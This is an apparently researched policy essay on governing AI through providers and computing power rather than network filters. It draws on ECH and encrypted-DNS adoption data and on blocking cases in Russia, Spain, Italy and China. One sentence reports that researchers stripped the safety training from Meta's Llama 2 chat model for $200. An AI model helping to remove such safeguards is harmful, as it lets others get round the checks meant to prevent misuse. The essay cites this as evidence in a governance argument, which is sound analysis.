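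The case for enforcing rules at the ends of the connection is stronger for AI than for most websites, because a chatbot's provider produces the answers itself instead of only storing and delivering what other people have written. It can therefore refuse to make an unlawful image, whereas a network filter can at best cut the connection. Likewise, a data centre operator can measure a customer's computing. On this view, the law should place each duty on whoever has the information needed to carry it out. Britain's planned duties for standalone chatbots follow the same logic.

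In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue for governing AI through computing power. They come from universities, research institutes and OpenAI, a company that such rules would affect. They point out that AI developers need data, algorithms and chips, and that anyone can copy the first two at almost no cost once they are public. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

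Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects. Whoever holds a chip can stop others using it, and regulators can count chips and measure their performance. Training the most capable models takes thousands of them, housed in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the largest class, probably those above 100 megawatts, existed in 2023. The supply chain is also narrow, since one company, TSMC, makes most advanced AI chips and depends on machines that only ASML produces.

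Sastry and colleagues expect governments to regulate how companies offer AI to the public, but don't think this will be enough for the most severe risks. A trained model needs far less hardware to run than to train. If a company publishes its model or someone steals it, people can run copies that no provider supervises. A dangerous output, such as the design of a pathogen, can also spread far beyond where the model produced it. They propose regulating development as well, while it still requires large numbers of chips.

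Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, would give part of this job to the companies that rent out computing power. They compare these companies to banks, which governments require to identify customers, keep records and act against illicit payments. A cloud company would help protect models from theft, keep records of large customers, check what those customers say about their work and cut off any that break the rules. Heim and colleagues think it could probably tell whether a customer is training a large model, and how much computing the work has used, from data it mostly already has and without looking at the customer's code or data. But it couldn't tell in this way what data the model learned from, or whether the developer had run a particular safety test.

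Heim and colleagues call a cloud company an intermediary, and it isn't quite an end of the connection in the engineers' sense. Much like a network operator, it would judge from outward signs. It is still better placed to enforce rules than an internet provider, because it controls the machines that do the work and can cut off one customer without affecting another. It would also have to watch only a few very large customers.

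The proposal's supporters acknowledge that it has weaknesses. Many AI developers own their data centres, so they would be checking themselves. Others have close financial ties to a cloud company, which gives both a reason to misreport. A developer could also split its work among several clouds or move it to a country with laxer rules. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability. AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth of the training computation of GPT-4 but outperformed people at its task. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 chat model with one chip and $200.

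Political support can also disappear. Both groups drew on Executive Order 14110, the 2023 US order that required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### Whether this only moves the power

A sceptic may say that these proposals move control from internet providers to a few AI and cloud companies, which would read people's conversations on the state's behalf. Supporters of enforcement at the ends share some of this worry. Nottingham calls data collection inside otherwise secure connections a major problem and worries about the concentration of power on the internet. Sastry and colleagues warn that central control of computing could entrench existing inequalities and tempt companies to capture their regulators. Heim and colleagues think the cost of compliance could keep smaller cloud companies out of the market. They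 also mention that in 2022 the US government used a law on foreign surveillance to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts.

Part of the objection has a good answer. The AI provider is already a party to the conversation, so regulating it doesn't add another party, as an interception proxy would. Many product rules also don't require companies to report on their users. A company can make its image generator refuse to undress people without telling the police who asked. Records of computing use contain no conversations, and Sastry and colleagues would exempt consumer hardware and small-scale computing. They estimated that renting enough computing power to reach the US reporting threshold would cost at least $100 million, far more than an individual or university laboratory would spend.

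The answer is much weaker if the law makes an AI provider search conversations, store them for longer or report users. A provider that can read every message may read very few and delete them soon afterwards. A legal duty could make it read more and keep messages longer, and the resulting records would reveal far more than an internet provider can learn from encrypted traffic. If the law applied to every AI provider, users couldn't escape it by switching to a competitor. Sastry and colleagues recommend limits on what regulators can ask for, opportunities for judicial review and public reports on how regulators use their powers. These would help, but a government that wants to read conversations is unlikely to impose them on itself. The case for enforcing rules at the ends of the connection is therefore much stronger for rules about what a model will do than for rules that make its provider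 monitor users.

It also offers little against a company that ignores regulators and has no assets in the country for them to seize. Barnes and colleagues accept that some filtering will happen away from the endpoints, and a network block may be a government's only remaining option against such a company.

### What evidence could settle

The two sides disagree partly about values, such as how many lawful sites it is acceptable to block to stop a harmful one. But they also make different predictions, which measurements and past cases can test.

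The selectivity argument depends on encrypted DNS and ECH being widely used, and on AI services sharing IP addresses with other sites. If most connections still carry a readable server name, or go to an address that only one AI company uses, filters have lost much less than the argument implies.

Engineers expect network blocks to cut off lawful sites, weaken security and encourage the use of evasion tools. Supporters of blocking think a carefully drafted order can limit this harm. The record of countries that have filtered encrypted traffic shows how many unrelated services they disrupted and whether they backed down.

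**Do blocks reduce use?** Barnes and colleagues cite research by Poort and others, who found that blocking The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, had no lasting net effect on the number of people downloading from illegal sources. Chatbot users may be less persistent than people looking for free films, or they may move to another chatbot. A regulator would learn little from a drop in visits to the blocked site in the first week. It needs to know how many people, several months later, still use any service for the purpose it wanted to stop.

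If the size and timing of encrypted messages revealed the subject of a conversation, a network operator could enforce some rules about content without decrypting the messages. The operator could also spy on conversations that people believe are private, so such a finding would strengthen the engineers' case for hiding more.

AI providers and data centres may not enforce AI rules any better than network filters do. A provider may see a prompt but misjudge it, or have a user's account but not know their age or country. A data centre operator may have usage records but fail to recognise a training run that a customer has disguised. Access to this evidence helps little if people can evade these checks as easily as they evade a filter, so the fair comparison is between what network blocks and providers have achieved in practice.

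## How much of the traffic is hidden today

A network can still read the site name in nearly every encrypted connection that crosses it. ECH hides that name, but *A Browser's Perspective* (Mansfeld and Inden, 2026) reported in July that Firefox used it on only about 0.3% of its TLS connections. Mansfeld and Inden both work for Mozilla, which makes Firefox. TLS 1.3 is close to universal and hides the server's certificate from most filters. Encrypted DNS carries a minority of lookups and hides them from some filters.

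### TLS 1.3

Firefox loads about 89% of pages on desktop computers over HTTPS, which TLS protects. Mansfeld and Inden count another 6% as unencrypted traffic to local addresses, which leaves about 5% unencrypted on the wider internet.

TechnologyChecker, a company that tracks web technology, gives Cloudflare's latest figures in *HTTP Protocol Adoption Q3 2026* (2026). From July to September 2026, TLS 1.3 carried 72.7% of the encrypted requests Cloudflare handled, and QUIC carried another 21.2%. QUIC is a newer way of carrying web traffic that has TLS 1.3 built in, so about 94% of requests used the current version of TLS. TLS 1.2 had fallen to 6.1%, from 7.4% a year earlier, and was more common in Russia (10.9%) than in Japan (3.8%).

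These figures cover requests to Cloudflare's customers, and bots sent more than a third of those requests, so the figures only partly reflect what people do online. The September data are also provisional. But even a large error would not change the conclusion that filters reading names in certificates, as Reliance Jio's did, now fail on the great majority of connections.

Observers can still read the server name, even in QUIC. QUIC encrypts its opening message, but with keys that anyone watching can work out from the message itself. Merlach, Trevisan and Giordano (*Encrypted Client Hello Is Coming*, 2025) read site names this way when they recorded 106 million QUIC connections from a university campus in February 2025.

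### Encrypted DNS

Cloudflare also runs a large public DNS server, known by its address, 1.1.1.1. According to TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026), 12.9% of the queries the server received from July to September 2026 were encrypted, compared with 11.6% a year earlier. Slightly more than half of the encrypted queries used DNS-over-TLS, which gives lookups their own encrypted connection, and the rest used DNS-over-HTTPS. Only DNS-over-HTTPS is growing, and in September it overtook DNS-over-TLS, with 6.7% of queries against 6.4%. This matters to network operators because they find DNS-over-HTTPS harder to identify.

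The 12.9% could overstate or understate the share of DNS lookups that people's devices encrypt. When Cloudflare first published the statistics in 2025, Belson, Rodrigues and colleagues warned in *Some TXT about, and A PTR to, new DNS insights on Cloudflare* that they left out the encrypted queries the company answers for Mozilla and other large platforms. Those queries come from people whose browsers encrypt lookups automatically, so the omission probably matters a good deal. Some internet providers also forward their customers' queries to 1.1.1.1, and an unencrypted query from a provider's server doesn't show how the customer's device sent it. On the other hand, the figures exclude the many people who use their internet provider's own DNS server.

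A regulator can still expect a DNS block to catch many lookups, but it can't tell from these figures what share of a country's users would escape the block.

### How many sites and connections use ECH

*The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*, a 2026 study from the Hasso Plattner Institute by Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues, has the fullest published measurements of ECH. It combines a scan of websites, Mozilla's records of Firefox's behavior, and a test of what happens when a browser loads a whole page.

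The scan covered 13.4 million domains from several merged lists of popular sites. It checked each domain's DNS records repeatedly between August 2024 and February 2025 for an ECH key. On 19 February 2025, 1.1 million domains, or 8.2%, had one. Cloudflare ran 99.99% of these. Nearly all the growth in domains with keys came in August and September 2024, when Cloudflare switched ECH on by default for customers on its free plan.

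The Firefox records from April to September 2025 show that browsers could rarely use those keys. Firefox made about 180 million real ECH connections a day over TCP, the older way of carrying web traffic. It also made more than 60 billion a day in which the ECH field contained only random data.

These placeholders are part of a scheme called GREASE, short for "Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility". A browser that has no ECH key for a site fills the field with meaningless data of the right shape and puts the site's real name in the usual readable place, so the connection is no more private than it would be without the placeholder. Rescorla and colleagues specify that a server that doesn't support ECH continues with the readable message.

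Placeholders have two purposes. The first is to get middleboxes to accept ECH. Manufacturers tend to design middleboxes around existing traffic, and some middleboxes drop messages that contain anything unfamiliar. If browsers always send the ECH field, manufacturers find out early that their equipment has to tolerate it. The second purpose is to make ECH harder to block. An operator that drops every message with the field would cut off most of what current browsers send, so it needs a better way to tell real ECH from placeholders.

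Placeholders also make adoption easy to overstate. On the university network, Merlach and colleagues found an ECH field in 59% of QUIC connections, but almost all of these were placeholders. Only Cloudflare's servers supported ECH, and just 1.96% of connections to them actually used it. ECH keys come through DNS, and only 3.8% of the campus's queries for the record type that contains them got any answer. Students at one university may not be typical, but the Firefox data also suggest that real use is low.

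Hajda and colleagues also estimate that on a median day 21% of Firefox users made at least one real ECH connection, although only 0.3% of connections (180 million out of 60 billion) used it. The figures differ so much because a browser may open hundreds of connections in a day, many of them for images, scripts and advertisements. Someone who visits a single small site behind Cloudflare counts as an ECH user even if every other connection that day exposed a site's name. The share of connections is therefore more useful to a network trying to recognise visits to a particular service. Both the number of ECH users and the number of all users are minimum estimates, so the true share of users could be somewhat higher or lower.

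### What a whole page load gives away

In July 2025 Hajda and colleagues tested what ECH protects in practice. They took the domains with ECH keys from a ranking of the top million sites, opened each in Firefox with encrypted DNS on, and recorded every connection the browser made. They got complete results for 150,778 domains. They counted a name as exposed if the browser made any relevant connection without ECH or without encrypted DNS.

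| Connections that had to be protected | Share of domains where all of them were |
|---|---|
| The first connection to the site | 97.28% |
| All connections to the site's own domain, including its subdomains | 91.10% |
| All connections to that domain and any others the browser passed through in redirects | 85.25% |
| All connections needed to load the page | 0.26% |

ECH hid the name of the requested site in about 97% of cases (first row), yet 99.7% of page loads exposed at least one name (last row). This is possible because an ordinary page also loads material from many other companies, such as an analytics firm or an advertising network. If one of those companies lacks ECH, the network can read that company's name. That doesn't reveal which site the person was visiting, which is the name ECH is meant to protect.

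However, it may be able to guess the site, because a particular combination of outside companies could be distinctive enough to identify it. Hajda and colleagues leave that question open.

The second row matters more for AI services. In 5,207 cases, the main domain used ECH correctly while one of its subdomains, such as one beginning with "www" or "api", consistently did not. Suppose a chatbot's home page uses ECH but sends each question to a separate "api" address that doesn't. A network operator can't see the company's name when the user opens the home page, but can see it when the user asks a question. To prevent this, the company would have to protect every name it uses, including any run by an outside contractor.

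Browsers receive ECH keys through DNS, but only 15 of the 1.1 million domains signed their DNS records so that software can detect tampering. Unless the lookup is encrypted, a network could alter the answer containing the key and prevent ECH from starting. ECH therefore needs encrypted DNS both to hide the lookup and to protect the key.

### Newer figures and software support

Mansfeld and Inden reported in July 2026 that 0.3% of connections used ECH, the same share that the 2025 Firefox data imply. The share was higher, about 1.4%, among connections over HTTP/3, the version of the web's protocol that runs on QUIC. ECH use has limited room to grow unless more websites publish ECH keys. In data from the test version of Firefox, only about 16% of the DNS records that could hold an ECH key did, and Mansfeld and Inden remark that few sites publish such records.

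Sites with ECH are mostly small, so they probably account for few connections. Most of them got ECH by being on a free plan, and the services that attract most web traffic are unlikely to be on one.

The software that other hosts would need is new. OpenSSL (2026) added ECH to its encryption library in version 4.0, released on 14 April 2026. In *ECH Is Done, But Can We Make It Work?*, Ristić (2026), who writes a newsletter on web encryption, says that OpenSSL powers the vast majority of servers. He expects the new version to take some years to reach the operating systems they run on. Cautious administrators have another reason to wait, because 4.0 isn't a long-term release and OpenSSL will support it only until May 2027.

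The widely used web server NGINX added ECH in version 1.29.4, and Ristić notes that version 1.30.0 supports it too. When he wrote at the end of April, administrators still had to build NGINX with a suitable copy of OpenSSL. Its initial ECH support also lacked split mode, which keeps the front-end company from reading a site's traffic. Apache has added ECH to the development version of its web server.

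Firefox, Chrome and Edge all support ECH. Safari is the main exception; Hajda and colleagues list its support as experimental and off by default. In a post on Apple's support forum, *Enable Encrypted Client Hello (ECH, RFC 9849) by default on iOS/iPadOS*, a developer reported testing a site with working ECH and finding that Safari still sent the site's real name in readable form, as did other apps that use Apple's standard networking software. ECH worked when an app asked for it. An Apple engineer replied that he couldn't discuss unannounced plans. One developer's test is limited evidence, but if it is right, a chatbot's iPhone app reveals its server names to the network unless its developer has opted in to ECH.

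### The missing figures for AI services

No published measurement appears to show whether the main AI services use ECH for their own site names, or how many connections to those services use it. Hajda and colleagues built their list from popularity rankings, so it very likely included the best-known chatbots, but they published only totals. The figures from Mansfeld and Inden, Merlach and colleagues, and Cloudflare don't separate AI services either.

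This gap matters because an average of 0.3% could hide a chatbot with full ECH or one with none. A useful study would check the domain names used by each service's apps and by programmers, as well as its website, and repeat the check over time. It would also record which IP addresses each service uses and whether unrelated sites share them, since a chatbot on its own addresses gains little from ECH. The study wouldn't be especially difficult, because ECH keys are public and Hajda and colleagues have released their scanning software.

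Cloudflare turned ECH on automatically for free customers, so an obscure image generator on a free plan may have it even if its owner never thought about it. A large AI company that pays for hosting would more likely have to choose it. If this guess is right, ECH is currently most likely to hide the kind of site that regulators find hardest to reach with fines, and least likely to hide the famous chatbots on the short list. The ECH figures also leave out VPNs, which some people start using after a site is blocked.

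### One company with nearly all of it

Cloudflare's dominance helps hide site names from networks because a single ECH configuration there often covers more than a million domains, all behind one public name. Smaller hosts can't put nearly as many sites behind one name. Hajda and colleagues found independent deployments in which the configuration covered only one site and the public name was the site's own, so ECH hid nothing.

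Cloudflare's shared name also makes ECH easy to single out. The placeholder scheme disguises the ECH field, but all real ECH connections to Cloudflare show the same public name, which is used for nothing else. A filter that blocks that name, as Russia's has done, stops ECH for every Cloudflare site that uses it. Ristić thinks browsers should ideally be able to use a name picked at random from all the sites at the same host, which would remove the signal, but they can't do this yet.

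A regulator who used such a filter to block one AI service would also block a million or so lawful sites, and the filter's operator still would not know who had been visiting the banned service. The filter makes more sense as a way to push Cloudflare and its customers to give up ECH, which would end the blocking and let filters read site names again.

Cloudflare could also disable ECH for all its customers. Hajda and colleagues cite an earlier study in which ECH use among popular sites fell almost to zero while the company had temporarily disabled it. This required no changes to standards or browsers. A government with enough influence over Cloudflare could therefore undo most of today's ECH without changing its own networks, and one with less influence could try threatening the company's other business in the country.

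Pressure on Cloudflare can also be narrower. The company still sees which site each visitor wants, so it could stop serving a single image generator, under a court order or by agreement, and keep serving its other sites. This would fail if the generator moved to a host that ignored such requests.

Hajda and colleagues want other large hosting providers to adopt ECH, partly to make it harder to block. If several did, a filter would have to recognise several public names and disrupt more lawful sites, and no single company could switch ECH off for everyone. Each site would still be hidden only among its own host's customers, so most of the gain would come from the biggest providers.

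## What happened when networks filtered encrypted traffic

Engineers predicted that filtering encrypted traffic would break lawful services, and supporters of blocking answered that carefully drafted orders could limit the damage. Courts and regulators in Russia, Spain and Italy have since tried filtering on a large scale, and China has done it for decades. The oldest useful evidence comes from a case that involved no blocking order.

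### The middleboxes that held up TLS 1.3

In 2016 Cloudflare became the first major provider to switch on TLS 1.3 by default for websites. More than a year later, none of the main browsers had done the same. In *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet*, a late 2017 post on Cloudflare's blog, Sullivan traced the delay to middleboxes, which employers and mobile carriers used to inspect traffic and some internet providers used to block banned sites by server name.

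Middleboxes that filtered encrypted traffic had to interpret the opening messages of TLS, which had kept roughly the same form for twenty years. Manufacturers had come to treat parts of those messages as fixed, although the standard allowed them to change. Engineers call this ossification. A manufacturer gets no sign of the mistake until a new version of TLS arrives.

Servers failed first. A device is supposed to state the newest version of TLS it supports, and the server should answer with the newest version they both support. When researchers scanned the internet using the new version number, more than 3% of servers in many of the scans closed the connection instead. The designers of TLS worked around this by leaving the old number in place and listing the versions the device actually supports in a separate field.

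In February 2017, Chrome and Firefox switched on TLS 1.3 for a share of their users. Firefox reached Cloudflare 97.8% of the time with TLS 1.2 and 96.1% with TLS 1.3. Chrome reached Gmail 98.3% of the time with TLS 1.2 and 92.3% with TLS 1.3. Some users could reach every website with TLS 1.2 but none with TLS 1.3, which suggests that equipment near them caused the failures.

Other tests gave smaller gaps. Rescorla (2017), in *Update on TLS 1.3 Middlebox Issues*, told the IETF's TLS group that the extra failures ranged from minimal in Facebook's measurements to about 1.5% in Firefox's and 3.4% in Chrome's. The companies had tested different mixes of phones, home computers and office machines, so their figures probably can't be combined into one number. Even 1.5% was too high for a browser maker, since people expect websites to keep working after an update.

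Browsers had solved the same problem before by retrying a failed connection with an older version of TLS. But anyone on the network path could fake a failure and push the browser back to a version with known weaknesses. In 2014 Bodo Möller published an attack called POODLE that exploited this. Firefox and Chrome had only recently removed the retry, and their makers did not want to restore it.

Kyle Nekritz of Facebook proposed making TLS 1.3 look like the previous version. The designers restored several fields that TLS 1.3 had dropped. According to a later post by Cloudflare, they also made each new connection look like a resumed one. Older versions of TLS send no readable certificate when they resume a connection, so a middlebox would not expect to find one. Rescorla described the changes as annoying but superficial, because they left the cryptography alone.

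The disguise worked in an experiment with about 160,000 people using a test version of Firefox, reported in *Preliminary data on Firefox TLS 1.3 Middlebox experiment* (Rescorla, 2017). Each browser tried to reach the same Google address five times with each of three protocols, and a protocol counted as failing for a user only if all five attempts failed. TLS 1.2 failed for 1.58% of users, the undisguised draft of TLS 1.3 for 2.91%, and the disguised draft for 1.63%, which was statistically indistinguishable from TLS 1.2.

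Chrome and Firefox then turned on TLS 1.3 for everyone, and within months its share of connections to Cloudflare's sites rose from 0.06% to between 5% and 6%. In the notice *Intent to Implement and Ship*, the Chrome team warned that people behind certain Cisco firewalls would still lose access to sites that supported TLS 1.3, although the team had reported the fault to Cisco the previous December.

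Equipment that depended on reading traffic delayed better encryption by more than a year, though no one had decided that it should, but it didn't prevent the change. Protocol designers also learned from the episode to expect interference. The random placeholders that now accompany ECH come from a proposal by David Benjamin of Google to prevent a repeat.

### Telegram in Russia

On 13 April 2018 a Moscow court ordered internet providers to block Telegram, a messaging app. The company had refused to give the FSB, Russia's security service, the keys to decrypt its users' messages. Mobile operators began blocking it on 16 April, the day the media regulator Roskomnadzor received the ruling, according to TASS's *Russian media watchdog unblocks 2.7 mln IP addresses belonging to Amazon*.

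Telegram kept working by using addresses that belonged to Amazon and Google, whose clouds rent computers to many other companies. Roskomnadzor couldn't tell from the addresses which connections were Telegram's, but it blocked the addresses in bulk anyway. By 17 April it had blocked more than 2 million, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Regulator Blocks Over 2M Amazon, Google IP Addresses After Telegram Ban* (2018). As a result, Amazon's and Google's clouds stopped working in Russia, and some universities and national news outlets lost their websites, Fortune reported (2020).

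Telegram itself suffered only sporadic outages, according to Riddle, an online journal about Russian politics. Roskomnadzor gradually cut its list of blocked addresses from millions to about 650,000. It lifted the ban on 18 June 2020, and the list soon shrank to little more than 30,000. Over the two years of the ban, Telegram's user base in Russia grew from roughly 15 million to 30 million. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, used the 30 million figure when he asked the authorities to unblock the app, so it may be the company's own. Telegram was also growing quickly in other countries, so the ban may have slowed its growth in Russia a little but did not stop it.

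There are two explanations for why Russia lifted its ban on Telegram in 2020. Roskomnadzor's statement, carried by Meduza (2020), praised Durov's readiness to combat terrorism and extremism. The Kremlin's critics called the decision an admission of defeat, according to The Next Web's *Russia lifts futile two-year ban on Telegram Messenger* (2020). Durov had said he would hand over terrorist suspects' phone numbers and IP addresses under certain conditions, and Freedom House's *Russia* (2020) objected that the lifting of the ban depended on such cooperation. But he made that offer in late 2018, about a year and a half before Roskomnadzor lifted the ban, so it can't be the whole reason. The failure of the block probably mattered more.

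Telegram's case is relevant to AI because many AI services also run in rented clouds. Most commercial chatbot companies would not keep changing IP addresses to defy a court, but a regulator trying to block one that did would face the same problem as Roskomnadzor.

### Russia's block on ECH

In November 2024, soon after Cloudflare switched on ECH for its free customers, Roskomnadzor began using its centrally controlled filters to block ECH. It declared the extension illegal and advised Russian site owners to stop using Cloudflare, according to heise online's *Blockade by censorship authority*.

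The filter blocks a connection only if it contains both the ECH field and the shared public name that Cloudflare uses for ECH. This is much narrower than the Telegram block, which cut off whole ranges of addresses regardless of what people used them for. A visitor whose browser did not support ECH could still open the same website, unless Roskomnadzor had banned the site itself.

It isn't clear how much this broke. It could have affected every Cloudflare site that used ECH, but people in the Russian hosting business who spoke to the newspaper RBK disagreed about how important Cloudflare was. One estimated it had 44% of the Russian market for content delivery. The head of a Russian competitor said most site owners had already left Cloudflare by early 2022, around the time of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

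The burden fell mostly on small sites. Heise online found that sites on Cloudflare's free plan couldn't switch off ECH on its own without paying for an add-on. Heise's test account could only disable TLS 1.3 entirely, which would have made the site less secure. A manager at Selectel, a Russian hosting company, said that replacing everything Cloudflare offers would take some users a lot of time and money.

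Roskomnadzor recommended that sites use domestic delivery networks and a state system that protects against floods of hostile traffic. This advice probably matters more in the long run than the filter. A Russian delivery network must obey Roskomnadzor and can read the name of every site it serves, so once a site moves there, the regulator no longer needs to identify it from outside the network.

Unlike the Telegram ban, the ECH block does not seem to have ended. The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a nonprofit that measures censorship with the help of volunteers, presents evidence in its slides *Measuring and Understanding ECH Deployment* (2025) that some networks deliberately interfere with ECH, in part by blocking the public name. Ristić takes Russia's reaction as a sign that ECH is needed, and other engineers are likely to agree.

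### Football streams in Spain

LaLiga, Spain's top football league, estimates that illegal broadcasts cost its clubs €600 million to €700 million a year. In December 2024, LaLiga and a Telefónica company that broadcasts its matches obtained an order from a commercial court in Barcelona requiring Spain's largest internet providers to block addresses linked to pirate streams during matches. The first blocks came in February 2025. A month later, LaLiga's president, Javier Tebas, reportedly said that they covered around 3,000 addresses each weekend.

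These blocks relied only on IP addresses, many of which belonged to Cloudflare and other companies that put large numbers of customers behind each one. The fullest measurement of the damage is in OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*, which covers January to June 2026. OONI compared volunteers' connections from Spain with those from a machine in Frankfurt. It treated an address as blocked if, within a single hour, more than 90% of attempts from a Spanish network failed while the address worked almost perfectly from Germany. It then looked up 9.2 million domains to find which used those addresses.

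About 554,500 domains, or 6% of the list, were unreachable on some Spanish network at some point. In a typical match hour, blocking between 4 and 20 addresses was enough to disrupt more than 400,000 domains. They included branches of Amnesty International, Greenpeace Argentina, the Australian Senate and a court in Bergamo. How many sites share an address made a much bigger difference than how many addresses the providers blocked:

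| Host | Addresses blocked | Domains affected |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare (main network) | 2,218 | 501,305 |
| Amazon (main network) | 4,286 | 11,647 |
| Squarespace, a website builder | 1 | 18,592 |

OONI's count of 554,500 domains is uncertain. OONI began its lookups only in May 2026, and for earlier football matches it had to assume that sites had been using the same addresses. Its list includes names from public certificate records, so many of the domains probably have few visitors, and a typical person in Spain would have noticed much less disruption than the total suggests. The count may also have missed some blocked addresses, because OONI's test for them was strict. According to Van der Sar's *Spain's Constitutional Court Won't Hear Challenge to LaLiga's Piracy IP Blocks*, published by the piracy news site TorrentFreak, Cloudflare paid for part of the research and LaLiga disputes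 the method. But OONI has published its data, and even a quarter of its figure would be well over 100,000 domains.

The measurements also support the providers on timing. Most began blocking shortly before a match and stopped shortly after it, with little spillover. OONI found a different blocking method at Digi, where people trying to reach affected addresses received a false certificate instead of the real site's.

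In 2023 the EU's intellectual property office published a paper on live-event piracy that anticipated much of this. The office accepted that blocking by address may be the only practical option when a host won't cooperate or a pirate service uses no domain names. It recommended blocking only for the length of the event and exempting addresses known to be used for shared hosting. Spain's system follows the first recommendation. If it followed the second, pirates could avoid the blocks by using Cloudflare, which is roughly LaLiga's complaint. TorrentFreak reported in *Judge Confirms LaLiga's Right to Block Cloudflare in Pursuit of IPTV Pirates* that LaLiga says the damage is limited and blames Cloudflare for not acting against pirates, while Cloudflare says LaLiga knew what would happen to the other sites.

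Owners of other sites caught by the blocks have had little help. When Carles Enric complained that the blocks had hit his website, LaLiga suggested he contact Cloudflare. Vodafone, one of the providers, told him there was "no effective, guaranteed or mandatory mechanism" to prevent collateral damage, according to Insider Sport (2026). In November 2026 the blocks cut off the customer support forum of Movistar, Telefónica's internet provider. The forum moved from Cloudflare to Amazon the next day, as Van der Sar reported in *Movistar Blocks Its Own Support Forum Under LaLiga Anti-Piracy Order*.

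None of this has ended the blocks. In March 2025 the Barcelona court dismissed challenges from Cloudflare and from RootedCON, a Spanish cybersecurity association. That October a committee of the Spanish Congress rejected a non-binding proposal to stop blocking by address. In February 2026 LaLiga and Telefónica reportedly obtained orders requiring two VPN companies, NordVPN and Proton VPN, to block 16 sites as well. The matchday blocks returned with the new season, according to Camiña's *¿Tienes problemas de conexión cuando hay partido?* (2026), written for Spain's public broadcaster. On 27 November 2026 the Constitutional Court declined to hear RootedCON's appeal because it lacked special constitutional significance. ADSLZone's *El Constitucional se pronuncia sobre los bloqueos de LaLiga* (2026) reports that the court also turned down Cloudflare's appeal, and that neither decision settled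 whether the blocks are lawful.

### Italy's Piracy Shield

Italy's system works faster and covers more kinds of company. Under a 2023 anti-piracy law, rights holders enter the domain names and IP addresses of pirate streams into a platform called Piracy Shield, and providers have 30 minutes to block them. *90th Minute*, by Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, describes the orders as coming from the communications regulator, AGCOM. But Cloudflare lawyers Nemeroff and Terrell say in *Standing up for the open Internet* that private companies decide what to block without prior review by a judge or official, and that a site's owner cannot object until after the site is blocked. The European Commission also criticised the lack of oversight in a June 2025 letter.

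According to Nemeroff and Terrell, the platform once blocked Google Drive for more than 12 hours and has also cut off Ukrainian government websites for schools and research. They have an obvious interest in the matter, but independent work supports their point. Sommese and colleagues, most at the University of Twente, reconstructed what the platform had blocked. Their summary in APNIC's *An Italian case study* (2025) reports that the blocking damaged hundreds of legitimate services, while pirates moved quickly to new domain names and IP addresses. The researchers want Italy to block by domain name first, set time limits and make it easier for owners to get a site unblocked.

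Evidence about the effect of Italy's Piracy Shield on piracy is mixed. TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield May Reduce Illegal Sports Streaming, Traffic Analysis Suggests* reported an early traffic analysis that suggested some reduction. Its later article, *Sports Piracy Damages Soar in Italy Despite ‘Piracy Shield’ Blocking Efforts*, described the effect on piracy rates as limited.

The dispute with Cloudflare began with its public DNS server, 1.1.1.1. According to heise online's *Cloudflare record fine*, AGCOM argued that Italians could systematically get round the blocks by using it. In February 2025 AGCOM ordered Cloudflare to block the listed sites too, by then more than 15,000 names and addresses. Cloudflare refused, and AGCOM fined it more than €14 million, with one commissioner voting against. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that AGCOM notified the company of the decision on 8 January 2026.

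AGCOM based the fine on 1% of Cloudflare's worldwide revenue. Cloudflare argues that the law counts only revenue earned in Italy, which would limit the fine to about €140,000. On 17 July 2026, a court in Rome rejected the company's challenges to the platform and the fine, and Cloudflare said it would appeal, according to Radiocor's *Piracy Shield*.

In both countries, the authorities started with internet providers, then moved on to companies that carry or answer the traffic of people who avoid the providers' filters. Britain's internet providers had predicted this, telling Ofcom that an order would have to cover every service likely to help provide access. Each addition closes a gap but also brings in a company with customers worldwide and a reason to fight the order.

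### Why lawful sites keep getting caught

The four blocking efforts went wrong in similar ways. Lawful services shared addresses or equipment with the target, and the operator didn't have, or didn't use, the information needed to tell them apart. TLS 1.3 had a related problem because middleboxes could not interpret its new messages, and some dropped everything they didn't recognize.

Websites now commonly share IP addresses. *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services*, by Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues, reports that fewer than 0.2% of domains ending in .com, .net or .org have their own IPv4 address (the older and scarcer kind), and that some addresses serve millions of domains. Even among the million most popular domains, only 9% have their own. The paper describes an Austrian case from 2022, in which an order to block a few Cloudflare addresses cut people off from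 thousands of unrelated websites. One of the researchers works for Cloudflare and another used to.

Encryption explains only part of this. When Spain began its blocks, almost every connection still showed a readable server name, so providers could have filtered many sites by name. They may have blocked by address instead because some pirate apps connect straight to an address without using a name, and because pirate sites on Cloudflare's free plan may be among the few that have ECH. A judge who orders blocking by address also gives providers no reason to be more precise. If ECH spreads beyond Cloudflare, filtering by name will become harder and blocking by address more tempting.

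French courts have ordered Cloudflare to block access from France to certain pirate sports sites "by any effective means". The company complies inside its own delivery network, where it can read each site's name, but does not block the sites on its public DNS resolver, 1.1.1.1. The broadcaster Canal+ sought penalties of €50,000 per site per day because Cloudflare had not also blocked the sites through DNS, but a Paris court refused, as Van der Sar reported in *Cloudflare Keeps 1.1.1.1 Out of Piracy Blocking, Escapes Penalties in France*.

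An obscure image generator behind a delivery network, unlike a chatbot with its own addresses, is much like a pirate streaming site, so a regulator who blocked its address could expect results like Spain's. The Spanish case also shows that a government may keep up a block that breaks many lawful sites, though engineers often assume it will back down. Russia backed down over Telegram after two years. Spanish courts and politicians have tolerated similar damage for almost as long, perhaps because each outage lasts a few hours and the people affected don't know whom to blame.

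### China

China is the strongest evidence that filtering can work. The authorities have built up their system since the late 1990s, and it keeps most people in mainland China off Google, YouTube, Facebook and many foreign news sites most of the time. Some people use VPNs to get around it, and estimates of how many vary widely. But the system would still succeed under a rule that aims to stop most people, as British law does.

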